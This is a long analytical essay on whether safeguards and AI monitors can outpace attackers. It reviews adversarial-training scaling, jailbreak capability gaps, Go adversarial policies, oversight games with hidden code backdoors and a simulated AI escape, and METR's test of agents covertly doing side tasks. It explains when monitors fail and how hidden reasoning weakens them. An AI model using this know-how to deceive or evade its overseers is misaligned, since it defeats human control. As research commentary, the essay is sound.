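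How to interpret AISI's fortyfold rise depends on a missing number, which is how much more the second model's developer spent on safeguards than the first's. If it spent ten times as much, the slope between the two models would be about 1.6, and an evader whose budget grew as fast as safeguard spending would be falling behind. If it spent a hundred times as much, the slope would be about 0.8, and the same evader would be catching up.

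## Does a larger or longer-thinking model raise the attacker's cost faster than the defender's?

Companies rarely publish what they spend on safeguards, but researchers who run both the attacker and the defender can measure how much computation each uses. They can also change a model's size or thinking time while keeping the rest of its design fixed, which outsiders comparing commercial models can't do.

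### Size on its own

Howe and colleagues ran such a contest between classifiers and automated attacks. They built their classifiers from Pythia, a family of language models all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text. The smallest had 7.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and the largest had 11.6 billion. They repeated many of the tests with Qwen2.5, a newer and stronger family.

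The classifiers' six tasks were to recognise spam, judge whether a film review was positive, pick the more helpful of two AI conversations, pick the more harmless of two, check whether two passwords matched, and decide which of two words was longer. The attacks searched for small additions to a text that would turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The attack success rate was the share of correctly classified texts for which the search worked.

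Before the classifiers had any training against attacks, larger ones were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On word length, size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models did better on reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

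The spam result matters most for monitors. The smallest Pythia classifier judged 98% of ordinary test emails correctly and the largest 99%, so the result doesn't come from small models being bad at the task. An email provider comparing only their accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one over the other.

Howe and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 models that had already learned to refuse harmful requests. The larger of these models were consistently harder to attack. The researchers suspect that larger models learn more from the same safety training, and their next experiment supports this.

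From the attacker's side the results were much more regular. More computation nearly always brought more success, roughly according to

odds of success = c · (attack compute)^k

where c and k are fixed numbers for a given model and attack. When success is rare, the success rate itself follows about the same power. If k were 0.5, for example, an attacker would have to quadruple the compute to go from a 1% success rate to 2%. Nothing in the tests suggested a point beyond which further searching was useless.

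### Training against attacks

The researchers then trained the classifiers on attacks. In each round they attacked some of the training texts, added 200 of the results to a growing pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and ordinary data. The attacks became stronger over the rounds. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually held steady or improved, so the classifiers had not started flagging everything.

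Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more compute that the total was higher. A defender would therefore prefer a large model if attack examples were scarce, but might prefer a small one if compute were scarce.

The paper's central graph plots the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the defender's training compute. Each line shows one Pythia model during adversarial training on the spam task. Every line has a slope below 1, so if both sides double their compute on a given model, the attacker gains an advantage.

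The lines for larger models, however, lie further up and to the left, closer to the region where attacking takes more compute than defending. Larger models need more compute to train, but each step of an attack on them also takes more compute. A defender who gets a bigger budget can therefore do better by moving to a larger model than by training the same one for longer.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could reverse the advantage. Suppose every line has a slope of 0.5, so that ten times as much training multiplies the attacker's cost by 3.2. Suppose also that a model ten times larger costs four times as much to attack after the same amount of training. A defender who makes both changes multiplies the attacker's cost by nearly 13, and the effective slope is 1.1. If the larger model cost only twice as much to attack, the attacker's cost would be multiplied by 6.3 and the effective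 slope would be 0.8. The advantage depends on how far each increase in size moves the line, and on whether later increases move it as far.

### What the extrapolation leaves out

Howe and colleagues say defence could eventually have the advantage if the trend continues, but their claim depends on several demanding conditions.

The first concerns who runs the model. In the experiment, the attacker runs the classifier on its own computers, so a larger classifier takes more compute to attack. A spammer who tests messages against an email provider's filter uses the provider's computers instead, so some of the protection that comes with size would disappear. However, the strongest attack in the experiment needed access to the classifier's internal workings, which an outsider would not have. The graph therefore best describes a monitor whose weights are public.

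The defender's axis also covers only adversarial training. It omits the cost of creating the larger model and of running it on every message, including innocent ones. Compute per word grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the largest Pythia filter takes about 1,500 times as much compute to run as the smallest. For a provider that handles billions of emails, that expense would become significant long before the attackers' expense did.

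The attacker's axis is incomplete in a different way. It shows the compute spent on each email when 2% of attacks succeed, so an attacker who needs just one success on any email should expect to use about 50 times that much. This multiplier doesn't change the slope. Reusing successful attacks could change it, but the main attack worked on each email separately, and the graph doesn't show whether one successful attack would have worked in thousands of messages.

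Finally, the lines describe one kind of attack, and a real defender seldom knows which kind is coming. Training on the strongest attack protected models of all sizes against a weaker one. When the researchers moved the added text to a somewhat different part of the message, the larger models kept most of their protection, while some smaller ones stopped improving. When they moved it to a completely unfamiliar position, no model was reliably protected, though they ran that test only once per model because it was expensive. The slopes were also lower against unfamiliar attacks than against the one used in training, so the defender gained even less from each doubling. Attacks are also improving. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that OpenAI's automated attacker finds more successful attacks when it has more compute.

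### More time to think

A defender can also keep the same model and let it reason for longer about each case, which researchers call spending more inference-time compute. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without extra training against the attacks.

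In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while an attacker controlled a passage that the model had been told to ignore. The attacker wanted a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the right answer plus one, so it was clear whether an attack had succeeded. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate fell towards zero as the model thought for longer. The same happened in most settings when the model had to answer a question from a web page containing planted instructions.

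The attack's success rate did not always fall steadily as the model thought longer. When the attacker wanted the model to give the right answer multiplied by seven, a little more thinking at first made the attack more successful, probably because the model needed some reasoning even to do what the attacker wanted. The model resisted only when it thought for longer still. A defender who tested only a small increase might have concluded that more thinking was harmful.

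The results were different for requests about misuse, such as questions about illegal acts. An automated attacker that could learn from its failures succeeded within a few tries, however long the model thought. The attacker's ability to adapt doesn't fully explain this, because a similar attacker failed on arithmetic once the model had enough time. Longer thinking also helped on harmful subjects when the attacks were fixed, making the model steadily more robust against a collection of 35 known jailbreaks. The defence failed when the attacker could adapt and the rule had unclear boundaries.

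Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of thinking, without knowing which level they faced. Their attacks covered erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm, and they kept going until they had 20 successful prompts at each level. The researchers then tried the successful prompts from each level on the other four.

| Thinking level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
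|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. With 20 successes per level, the differences among the middle three levels aren't meaningful, but the doubling is probably real. Doubling the attempts needed is still far from preventing success. The table doesn't list the compute used at each level, so we can't calculate from it how fast the number of attempts rises with compute.

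### Why thinking can't settle an unclear rule

Zaremba and colleagues compare the written policy to a law and the model to a judge. More time helps a judge apply a clear law correctly, but if the law doesn't settle a case, the judge still has to guess what lawmakers wanted, even after long thought.

In the researchers' misuse tests, it was often unclear whether an answer broke the policy. A question about plagiarism, for instance, might call for general information or for practical help with cheating, and human graders often disagreed about which answers were violations. The automated attacker frequently found questions that the policy arguably allowed the model to answer, even though the answers would help a wrongdoer. The researchers therefore attribute these cases to a mismatch between the grader's standard and the model's policy and don't count them as failures of robustness, though the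 distinction hardly matters to an attacker who gets a useful answer.

A simple model shows how this limits the cost of evasion. Let u be the share of an attacker's attempts that fall in the unclear area, and suppose the monitor allows all of those. Let m be the chance that it mistakenly allows an attempt that clearly breaks the rule. Then each attempt succeeds with probability

u + (1 − u)·m

Thinking lowers m but leaves u unchanged. With free, independent retries, the average number of tries per success is one divided by this probability.

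| Mistakes on clear cases (m) | Tries if the rule settles every case | Tries if 10% of attempts are unclear |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 3.6 |
| 2% | 50 | 8.5 |
| 0.2% | 500 | 9.8 |

With a complete rule, the attacker needs ten times as many tries for each tenfold improvement in the monitor's judgement. But if the rule leaves 10% of attempts unclear, the attacker needs at most ten tries on average, even against a monitor that makes no mistakes. An attacker who learns where the unclear area lies can aim for it, which raises the share of unclear attempts, u, and lowers the number of tries further.

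The defender could tell the monitor to block every unclear case, which would remove the limit but also stop innocent people who ask similar questions. A more precise rule is better where possible. Such rules are easier to write for some subjects than others, as AISI's point about biological misuse suggests.

### Replications on open models

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set reasoning limits ranging from 100 to 16,000 tokens, cutting the model off at the limit or prompting it to continue if it stopped early.

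Longer reasoning again helped where the instructions were explicit. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. Its success at keeping a secret phrase rose from about 60% to 80%. Refusal rates for harmful requests stayed almost the same. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every reasoning length. Wu and colleagues also suggest that ambiguity is the likely reason.

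If retries are free and independent, these figures imply that QwQ-32B's improvement on planted instructions would raise the average number of tries an attacker needs from about 1.5 to 4. That is 2.6 times as many tries for 160 times as much thinking, a slope of roughly 0.2. The attacks in this test didn't adapt, so a determined attacker might have done better. OpenAI's models came much closer to complete resistance on clear tasks, but the open models improved very slowly with more thinking.

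The researchers then considered an attacker who can read the model's reasoning as well as its answer. Here longer thinking made matters worse. They counted a failure whenever forbidden material appeared anywhere in the reasoning, and one 14-billion-parameter model's success at avoiding it during the planted-instruction tests fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit rose from 100 tokens to 16,000. The arithmetic behind this is simple. If each token has an independent chance p of revealing something it shouldn't, the chance of at least one such token among L is

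1 − (1 − p)^L

With p at one in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A secret is leaked as soon as it appears in visible reasoning, but a planted instruction does harm only if the model acts on it, and the model may mention the instruction only to reject it. Most large companies hide their models' raw reasoning, but this offers less protection when a model can use tools while it thinks, because it may take a harmful action before it reaches its final answer.

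### Thinking needs something to build on

Zaremba and colleagues found another exception in images. They tested a version of o1 that could read images on a public set of 200 pictures that other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard. The alterations caused the model to misclassify 46% of the pictures, and 39% even with the most thinking tested. If retries are free, the average number of tries an attacker needs rose only from 2.2 to 2.6, even though nobody had designed the alterations for this model and every picture had a correct answer.

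McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, hypothesize that this plateau occurs because thinking helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble something the model saw in training. Otherwise, they suggest, the model misreads the input and reasons from that mistake. In one example, a reasoning model with extra training against attacks was shown a picture of a weevil and mentioned the insect's characteristic snout 28 times. The ordinary version mentioned the snout four times, decided it was absent, and gave the wrong answer.

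The researchers tested three related image models, one with no training against attacks, one with light training and one with heavy training. An attacker gradually altered a picture to make the model misreport an object's shape, colour or texture. As a defence, the researchers gave the model a correct description and told it to trust the description over the picture. They repeated the description up to five times as a crude way to add computation. The table gives the average number of steps the attacker needed when it could make large alterations.

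| Earlier training against attacks | No description | Description once | Description five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

The model that was already robust gained far more than the others, both in steps and in proportion. But most of its gain came from receiving the description once. Repeating it five times added only about a quarter more steps, not much more than the error in the averages. The experiment is good evidence that a defensive instruction works better on a robust model, but weaker evidence that more computation keeps adding protection. When the researchers restricted the attacker to smaller alterations, the description also helped the lightly trained model, raising the number of steps the attacker needed from 19 to 27. The heavily trained model withstood all 100 steps even without the description.

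McDonald and colleagues also returned to the 200 altered pictures and asked models to reason step by step. The model with no special training improved from 38% correct to 44.5%, and the heavily trained one from 62% to 73%. They report that only the second gain was statistically significant. The two gains differ by only 4.5 percentage points, or nine pictures, so this comparison alone wouldn't establish much. But two much larger models showed a similar pattern. On a harder version of the test, one with 90 billion parameters went from 27% to 27.5%, and one with 72 billion went from 13% to 18%. Both gained more on the original, unaltered pictures.

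The amount of protection a defender gains from thinking therefore depends on the model's earlier training, rather than being fixed. That training also made the model worse at recognising unaltered pictures. Without step-by-step reasoning, the heavily trained model recognised 62% of them, compared with 69.5% for the model without that training.

### What happened to superhuman Go programs

If capability alone removed exploitable mistakes, it should have done so in the board game Go. The rules leave no ambiguity, an opponent can only place stones, and the best programs have been far better than any human for years. Although Go programs aren't monitors, we can use them to test whether great skill against ordinary opponents also protects a system against an opponent that has studied its weaknesses.

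Superhuman strength didn't protect KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained to beat it. The opponent lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring, apparently because KataGo doesn't recognise the danger. This opponent is otherwise so weak that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers learned to use the strategy without a computer's help and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

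KataGo's developer began adding such positions to its training in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two of their own. One put KataGo through nine rounds of training in which an adversary learned to beat it and it learned to resist. The other was a new program built on a transformer, the design behind language models, in case the older kind of network caused the weakness. The search figure in the table is how much the program looks ahead before each move, and KataGo is superhuman with a search of 64.

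| Program | Search per move | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the program's | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 10% | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
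| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

The defended versions of KataGo did well against the original adversary. These win rates come from new adversaries trained against each program, most of which used a variation of the same ring strategy. The variations look alike to human players, who can easily stop them. KataGo had learned to defend against particular variations but not against the strategy in general.

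Search, which is a Go program's form of thinking, reduced the adversaries' success but did not eliminate it. The undefended KataGo still lost 72% of its games with about 2,400 times as much search. Search worked much better against one adversary, which won 81% of games against the nine-round program at a search of 512 but only 4% at 4,096. Judged by that adversary alone, an eightfold increase in search meant each win took about 20 times as many games, a slope of roughly 1.4. But another adversary, trained with about five times as much compute, won 59% at a search of 4,096. A steep curve for one method therefore protects the defender only until a different method takes less compute per win.

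The compute shares in the table overstate the attackers' efficiency, because nearly all of KataGo's training went into playing Go well and very little into defence. Tseng and colleagues also list training compute in GPU-days (days of work by a single V100 chip), which allows a fairer comparison. The nine rounds of defence took about 6,600 GPU-days, including the practice adversaries. The adversary that beat the undefended program took about 2,200, and the one that won 59% of its games against the defended program took about 7,300. The defender therefore used about 6,600 GPU-days to raise the compute the attacker needed by about 5,100, or by less if someone could find an adversary that needs less training. The defence also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go, and the undefended version beat it in 66% of their games.

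Attackers need much less compute when they start from earlier work. The adversary that beat the May 2024 KataGo took about 3,700 GPU-days to train, but 3,400 of those went into its predecessor and only about 300 into adapting it. The defender had used even less compute in that exchange, since a few tenths of a per cent of its practice games dealt with these positions. In the nine-round contest, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a full defence may be possible if researchers can produce a large and varied enough collection of attacks with little compute.

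The transformer's defeat is harder to measure in compute. Its adversary used nearly five times as much compute as the transformer did, partly because the transformer was trained only briefly. But the defeat does show that the older network design was not the only cause of the weakness. Ju, Wu and colleagues had more success with a network that mixes the two designs, described in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025). It played better than a conventional network and cut the original attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. They measured that drop on 24 games from the 2022 research and did not train a new adversary against the network, which is the test that every earlier defence failed.

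In July 2026 the KataGo project released its first official version to support transformers, with networks it describes as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier ones. Their strength does not guarantee that they can resist a new adversary, since the versions that lost to adversaries in 2023 and 2024 were also the strongest of their time.

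## What happens when the evader becomes more capable too?

Evaders can use better AI as well as defenders can. A fraudster can rent a new language model on the same day as the email provider trying to stop the fraud. When the evader is itself an AI agent, the research that produces a better monitor may also produce a better evader. Howe and colleagues gave their attackers more compute but did not make them more intelligent, so their curves don't show what happens when both sides improve.

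### The capability gap

*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov et al., 2025) studied this by using language models as attackers. Each attacker tried to talk a target model into answering harmful requests, much as a human tester would, with about 25 attempts per request. The study tested more than 500 pairs of attacker and target.

They measured a model's capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning. To compare two models, they converted each score s to a logit,

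logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s))

and subtracted the target's logit from the attacker's. The result is the capability gap. A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 73% a logit of 1, 88% a logit of 2 and 95% a logit of 3. Logits stretch out the scores near the top, where going from 98% to 99% means making half as many mistakes.

The attack success rate followed a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 as the gap grows:

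success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(k·gap + b))

k sets how sharply the success rate changes with the gap, and b sets how often an attacker succeeds against an equally capable target. In the paper's median curve, k is 1.73 and b is −0.79. When the gap is zero, k has no effect and the success rate is 1/(1 + e^0.79), or about 31%. The rate falls to 7% when the target is one unit ahead (k·gap + b = −2.52) and rises to 72% when the attacker is one unit ahead (k·gap + b = 0.94).

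| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | −2 | 1.4% |
| 50% | 73% | −1 | 7% |
| 73% | 88% | −1 | 7% |
| 73% | 73% | 0 | 31% |
| 88% | 88% | 0 | 31% |
| 88% | 73% | 1 | 72% |

The attacker's success rate depends only on the gap between the two sides' scores, so equal progress on both sides leaves it unchanged. If both sides start with models that score 73% and the defender moves to one that scores 88%, the success rate falls from 31% to 7%, and the attacker needs about four times as many requests for each success. If the attacker then moves to a model that also scores 88%, the success rate returns to 31%.

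The same curve can be written in terms of odds. A model that gets 80% of questions right has benchmark odds of 4 to 1, and

odds of success = 0.45 · (attacker's benchmark odds / target's benchmark odds)^1.73

If the target doubles its benchmark odds, the attacker's odds of success fall by a factor of 3.3, but the attacker can restore them by doubling its own benchmark odds. The slope of the cost curve is therefore 1 for any k, if capability costs both sides the same. A larger k makes a lead more valuable to whichever side has it.

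A defender can benefit as long as evaders are stuck with older models. At the end of 2025, AISI estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best proprietary ones and reported that the delay had narrowed over two years. If leading models gained one logit unit a year and evaders were always six months behind, evaders would stay half a unit behind, and their success rate on the median curve would remain 16%. If the delay shrank to three months, the rate would rise to 23%, even if the defender's models kept improving at the same speed.

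The 31% comes from a median curve, so it is only a rough guide to any particular model. The measure of capability also becomes less reliable near the top of the scale. Models that score 98% and 99% are 0.7 units apart, but on a 1,000-question test they differ by only ten correct answers, so a few errors in the answer key could change the gap substantially.

### Two correlations that seem to disagree

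The paper reports an R² of 0.83 between capability and attack success, whereas AISI found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' robustness. If both are right, the two studies must have measured different things.

One difference is that AISI's data came from human attackers in a public competition, which *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 leading models to violate their policies, and over 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about one in 29. An automated attacker with 25 attempts and a set procedure is limited by its own ability. People can change their whole approach when one fails, and a crowd of 2,000 needs only one member to think of something that works. Against most models, attacks from the competition succeeded within ten queries on nearly every forbidden behaviour in a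 selected set. Any extra protection the more capable models had was too small to stop persistent people.

Safety training is another difference. Panfilov and colleagues got their R² of 0.83 after excluding four targets with unusually heavy safety training, which were much harder to attack than their capability predicted. AISI's sample probably varied more in safety training, because its models came from companies that differ widely in how much safety work they do.

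In the formula, safety training lowers b for the model that receives it. If it lowered b by 3, an equally capable attacker's success rate would fall from 31% to about 2%, and the attacker would need a lead of 1.7 units to get back to 31%. This level shift can have a far larger effect than one generation's improvement in general capability, but it doesn't change how the next unit of capability on either side affects the result.

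The range of models also matters, because a correlation is weaker when the things compared are more alike. Height, for example, predicts success at basketball better among all adults than among professional players. If the curve and scatter stayed the same but the models covered only a third of the range in capability, an R² of 0.83 would fall to about 0.35. The competition used only leading models, while Panfilov and colleagues used a more varied collection, so this difference probably explains some of the disagreement.

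The findings on human attackers still conflict. Panfilov and colleagues started from the concern that people's usual methods of testing models may stop working once models surpass the testers. If human ability is fixed, the curve implies that each new generation of models should be harder for people to attack, even without more safety work. AISI has seen little evidence of that. A likely reason is that an attacker's ability isn't fixed. An expert with better tools, like those Davies's team keeps developing, is a more capable attacker than the same expert was two years earlier.

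### Ratings for monitors and evaders

Each target in those experiments had to use the same model to recognise harmful requests and answer ordinary ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, separated the two roles. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it, and rated each model separately as a monitor and as an evader.

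The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win:

chance that the monitor wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((evader's rating − monitor's rating)/400))

Players with equal ratings each win half their games. A player who is 400 points ahead wins 10 games in 11, and one who is 800 points ahead wins 100 in 101.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected skill at any game to go through three stages. Below some minimum of general ability, a model can't play at all, as a toddler can't play chess. Above that, each point of general ability adds a fixed number of points to its rating in the game. Eventually it plays perfectly and can't improve, like an expert at noughts and crosses.

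A test of this used a counting game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a total, and the first to reach 21 wins. The ratings were flat for the weakest models, rose with general ability, and levelled off once models had found the game's simple winning strategy.

In the middle stage, suppose each point of general ability adds m points to a monitor's rating and v points to an evader's. If both sides gain the same amount of general ability, the monitor's lead changes by m − v for each point gained. Panfilov's curve corresponds to the case where m equals v, so the lead stays constant.

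An example with invented numbers shows how much the difference matters. Suppose a monitor is 200 points ahead of an evader of the same general ability, which gives the monitor a 76% chance of winning. The table shows how many tries the evader needs on average per success as both improve, assuming that tries are independent and failed tries carry no penalty.

| General ability gained by both sides | m = 1, v = 0.5 | m = v | m = 0.5, v = 1 |
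|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 400 | 11 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 800 | 33 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,200 | 101 | 4.2 | 1.1 |

In the last column, the monitor's skill rises more slowly than the evader's, and its chance of winning falls from 76% to 9%. The monitor has still improved by 600 points, and would win 99% of the time against the evader it faced at the start. Anyone who tests new monitors only on old evaders could therefore report steady progress even as the monitors' chance of beating current evaders falls.

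These numbers also have a direct connection to the cost curve. Suppose that each tenfold increase in spending buys the same number of points of general ability for either side. If the defender's spending, D, goes up, an evader that wants to keep the same chance of success has to gain m/v points for every point the monitor gains. Its spending therefore has to grow in proportion to

D^(m/v)

so the slope of the cost curve is m/v. With m at 0.5 and v at 1, a defender who spends ten times as much forces the evader to spend only 3.2 times as much. With the values reversed, the evader has to spend 100 times as much.

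The flat stages matter even more. If the monitor reaches its best possible play first, m is zero, and increasing its general capability doesn't raise the capability an evader needs. If evaders reach their limit first and it is far below the monitor's, no amount of general capability lets them catch up. Oversight would then be harder to evade, not only more expensive, for an evader with one chance, but an evader that could retry freely would still succeed eventually.

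### What the four games showed

Engels and colleagues ran their games with 14 models, the strongest of which was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025.

In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to work out which of the six players is secretly eliminating the others. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a third model, which counts as the monitor, judges which is right without seeing the source material. In Backdoor Code, the evader adds a hidden flaw to a program and the monitor inspects the result. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays the company's monitor, and a third narrates and decides whether the escape succeeded.

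| Game | Monitor's rating as general ability rises | Evader's rating as general ability rises | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster than the evader's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

In three of the four games, general ability helped monitors more than evaders. The reverse was true in Backdoor Code, the game that most resembles a job companies already give to AI monitors.

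To win, the evader had to write a flaw that left the program's normal tests passing, gave a wrong result on a chosen input, and escaped the monitor's notice. More capable models did better because they were better at writing flaws that worked, but their working flaws were no more likely to fool the monitor. Models that wrote working flaws almost every time would have nothing further to gain this way, and v would fall unless they also learned to hide the flaws better.

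The monitors in this game may also look better than they were. Even the strongest evaders did not win much more than half their games against the weakest monitors, but the rules as described have no penalty for false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every program would never have lost.

The percentages in the last column need some care because they are extrapolated to a 400-point gap between models. The 14 models spanned only 274 points of general ability, from 1,103 to 1,377. Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines and assumed that neither side would level off.

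They also assumed a chain of monitors, which they call nested scalable oversight. A trusted model checks a slightly more capable one. If the check succeeds, the more capable model becomes trusted and checks the next, up to the most capable model. Every check has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances for each check, and they chose the number of checks that maximized this product.

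Whether a chain helps depends on whether the game favours monitors when ability is equal. Suppose m and v are both 1, the evader is 800 points more capable in general, and the game gives monitors an 800-point advantage, so the two are evenly matched. A direct check then succeeds half the time. In a chain of four links, each monitor checks a model only 200 points more capable than itself. This leaves it with a net advantage of 600 points, so it wins 97% of the time, and all four checks succeed 88% of the time.

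If monitors have no such advantage in the game, a chain of checks succeeds less often than a direct check. A direct check across a gap of 400 points succeeds 9.1% of the time. Two links of 200 points each succeed 24% of the time, and both succeed only 5.8% of the time.

Even with the best number of links, the results for Mafia, Backdoor Code and Wargames are not much better than the 9.1% for a single check with no advantage. Debate's figure is far higher at 51.7%, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. Wargames has the lowest figure, even though general ability helped its monitors and hardly helped its evaders, because the evaders started well ahead. A favourable difference between m and v only helps the monitor if both sides improve for long enough. The estimates fall further as the gap widens beyond 400 points.

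Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the games are simple. The evaders were told to deceive but had not been trained to do it well. The debaters always opposed each other, while two advanced models might cooperate to mislead the judge. In Wargames, stronger models used much the same strategies as weaker ones, and describing an escape to a narrator is very different from carrying one out. The calculation for chains treats the links as independent, although a mistake at one link could make mistakes at the next more likely.

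### AI monitors watching AI agents

In January 2026, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, published early results from a more realistic experiment. METR gave AI agents an ordinary computer task and a second task to complete without alerting a monitor. The monitor, another AI model, knew only about the first task. It read a record of the agent's work and rated how likely it was that the agent had been doing something else.

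The six main tasks would take a person from two minutes to several hours, and the nine side tasks from about ten seconds to two hours. Some side tasks were harmless, such as counting the odd numbers in a list, while others involved installing software with a known security flaw. METR set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5% of the runs in which the agent did only its main task. It then counted how often an agent completed the side task without being flagged.

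Monitors caught agents more often when the monitors were more capable, and less often when the agents were more capable. METR measured capability by time horizon, which is roughly how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. When the monitors could not see the agents' reasoning, the ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's was a useful predictor of how often the agent succeeded. An agent with a two-hour horizon facing a monitor with a one-hour horizon has a ratio of 2, which stays the same if both horizons double.

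This looks like Panfilov's result, since a ratio can stay the same while both sides improve. But the correlation doesn't prove that the two sides matter equally. Success would also rise with the ratio if doubling the agent's horizon mattered twice as much as doubling the monitor's, and then equal progress would favour the agent. The best test would be whether success stays level among equally matched pairs as both become more capable. METR plots the pairs whose horizons are within 10% of each other but doesn't draw a trend from them.

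The data may be too noisy to settle this question. METR had 120 innocent runs for setting a threshold, so about six of them determined where it fell. In the worst cases, the uncertainty interval for an agent's success rate was around 50 percentage points wide. The six main tasks and nine side tasks are also too few to show which kinds of work are hard to monitor. METR found no convincing relation between a task's length and how easily monitors caught the agent.

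Some of the weaker monitors also couldn't read the longest records, and METR counted those runs as unsuspicious. This affected 23% of the runs for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the worst case, and less than 4% for most of the others. This scoring rule makes older monitors look worse than they would if they had read the long records in pieces. Most of these failures involved records that included the agent's reasoning, so they should have had less effect on the trend when the reasoning was hidden from the monitor.

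METR's agents seldom disguised what they were doing and often behaved quite suspiciously. GPT-5, the most capable agent in the test, completed its side tasks in 91% of runs but still did things that gave it away. As in Backdoor Code, part of the more capable evaders' advantage probably came from being better at the forbidden task. METR also did little to optimise its monitors' performance. Some of the strongest monitors detected odd behaviour but too readily classified it as innocent, which better instructions might correct.

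Some side tasks were also unfair tests of the monitor. An agent could work out a short answer entirely in its hidden reasoning, leaving almost no evidence in the record for even a more capable monitor to find. METR plans to test separately whether agents can act without being noticed and whether they can think without leaving a trace.

All of METR's agents had instructions to avoid alerting an observer. *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* (Kale, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied what the agents and monitors knew. Monitors caught agents much less often when the agents knew they were being watched, and giving the monitors more information helped less than expected.

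### What the agent doesn't write down

METR's article now reports that access to GPT-5's reasoning raised the catch rate from 52% to 80%, an increase of 28 percentage points. The summary at the top still gives the outdated increase of over 50 points. According to the article's list of corrections, METR first reported rates of 39% and 92%, changed them to 30% and 88% in January 2026, and replaced those with the present figures in July.

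These are averages over all the monitors, weak and strong, for runs in which GPT-5 completed the side task. At these rates, an agent that could retry independently and without penalty would need about 5 tries per success when its reasoning is visible and about 2 when it is hidden. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the catch rate rose only from 72% to 78%. That may be because METR had only summaries of its reasoning, or because monitors already caught it so often without them. The two models' results come from different sets of runs, so they don't show which model is easier to monitor.

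A monitor that depends on reading an agent's reasoning could lose this advantage as agents become more capable. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) measured what models can do without writing out any reasoning. The length of task they can complete, measured by how long it takes people, has doubled roughly every year. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. If the trend continued, models would reach about 24 minutes three years later. The tasks are mostly test questions, and planning to deceive a monitor might be harder or easier to do without written reasoning than answering a test question of the same length.

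### Skill that doesn't come from general ability

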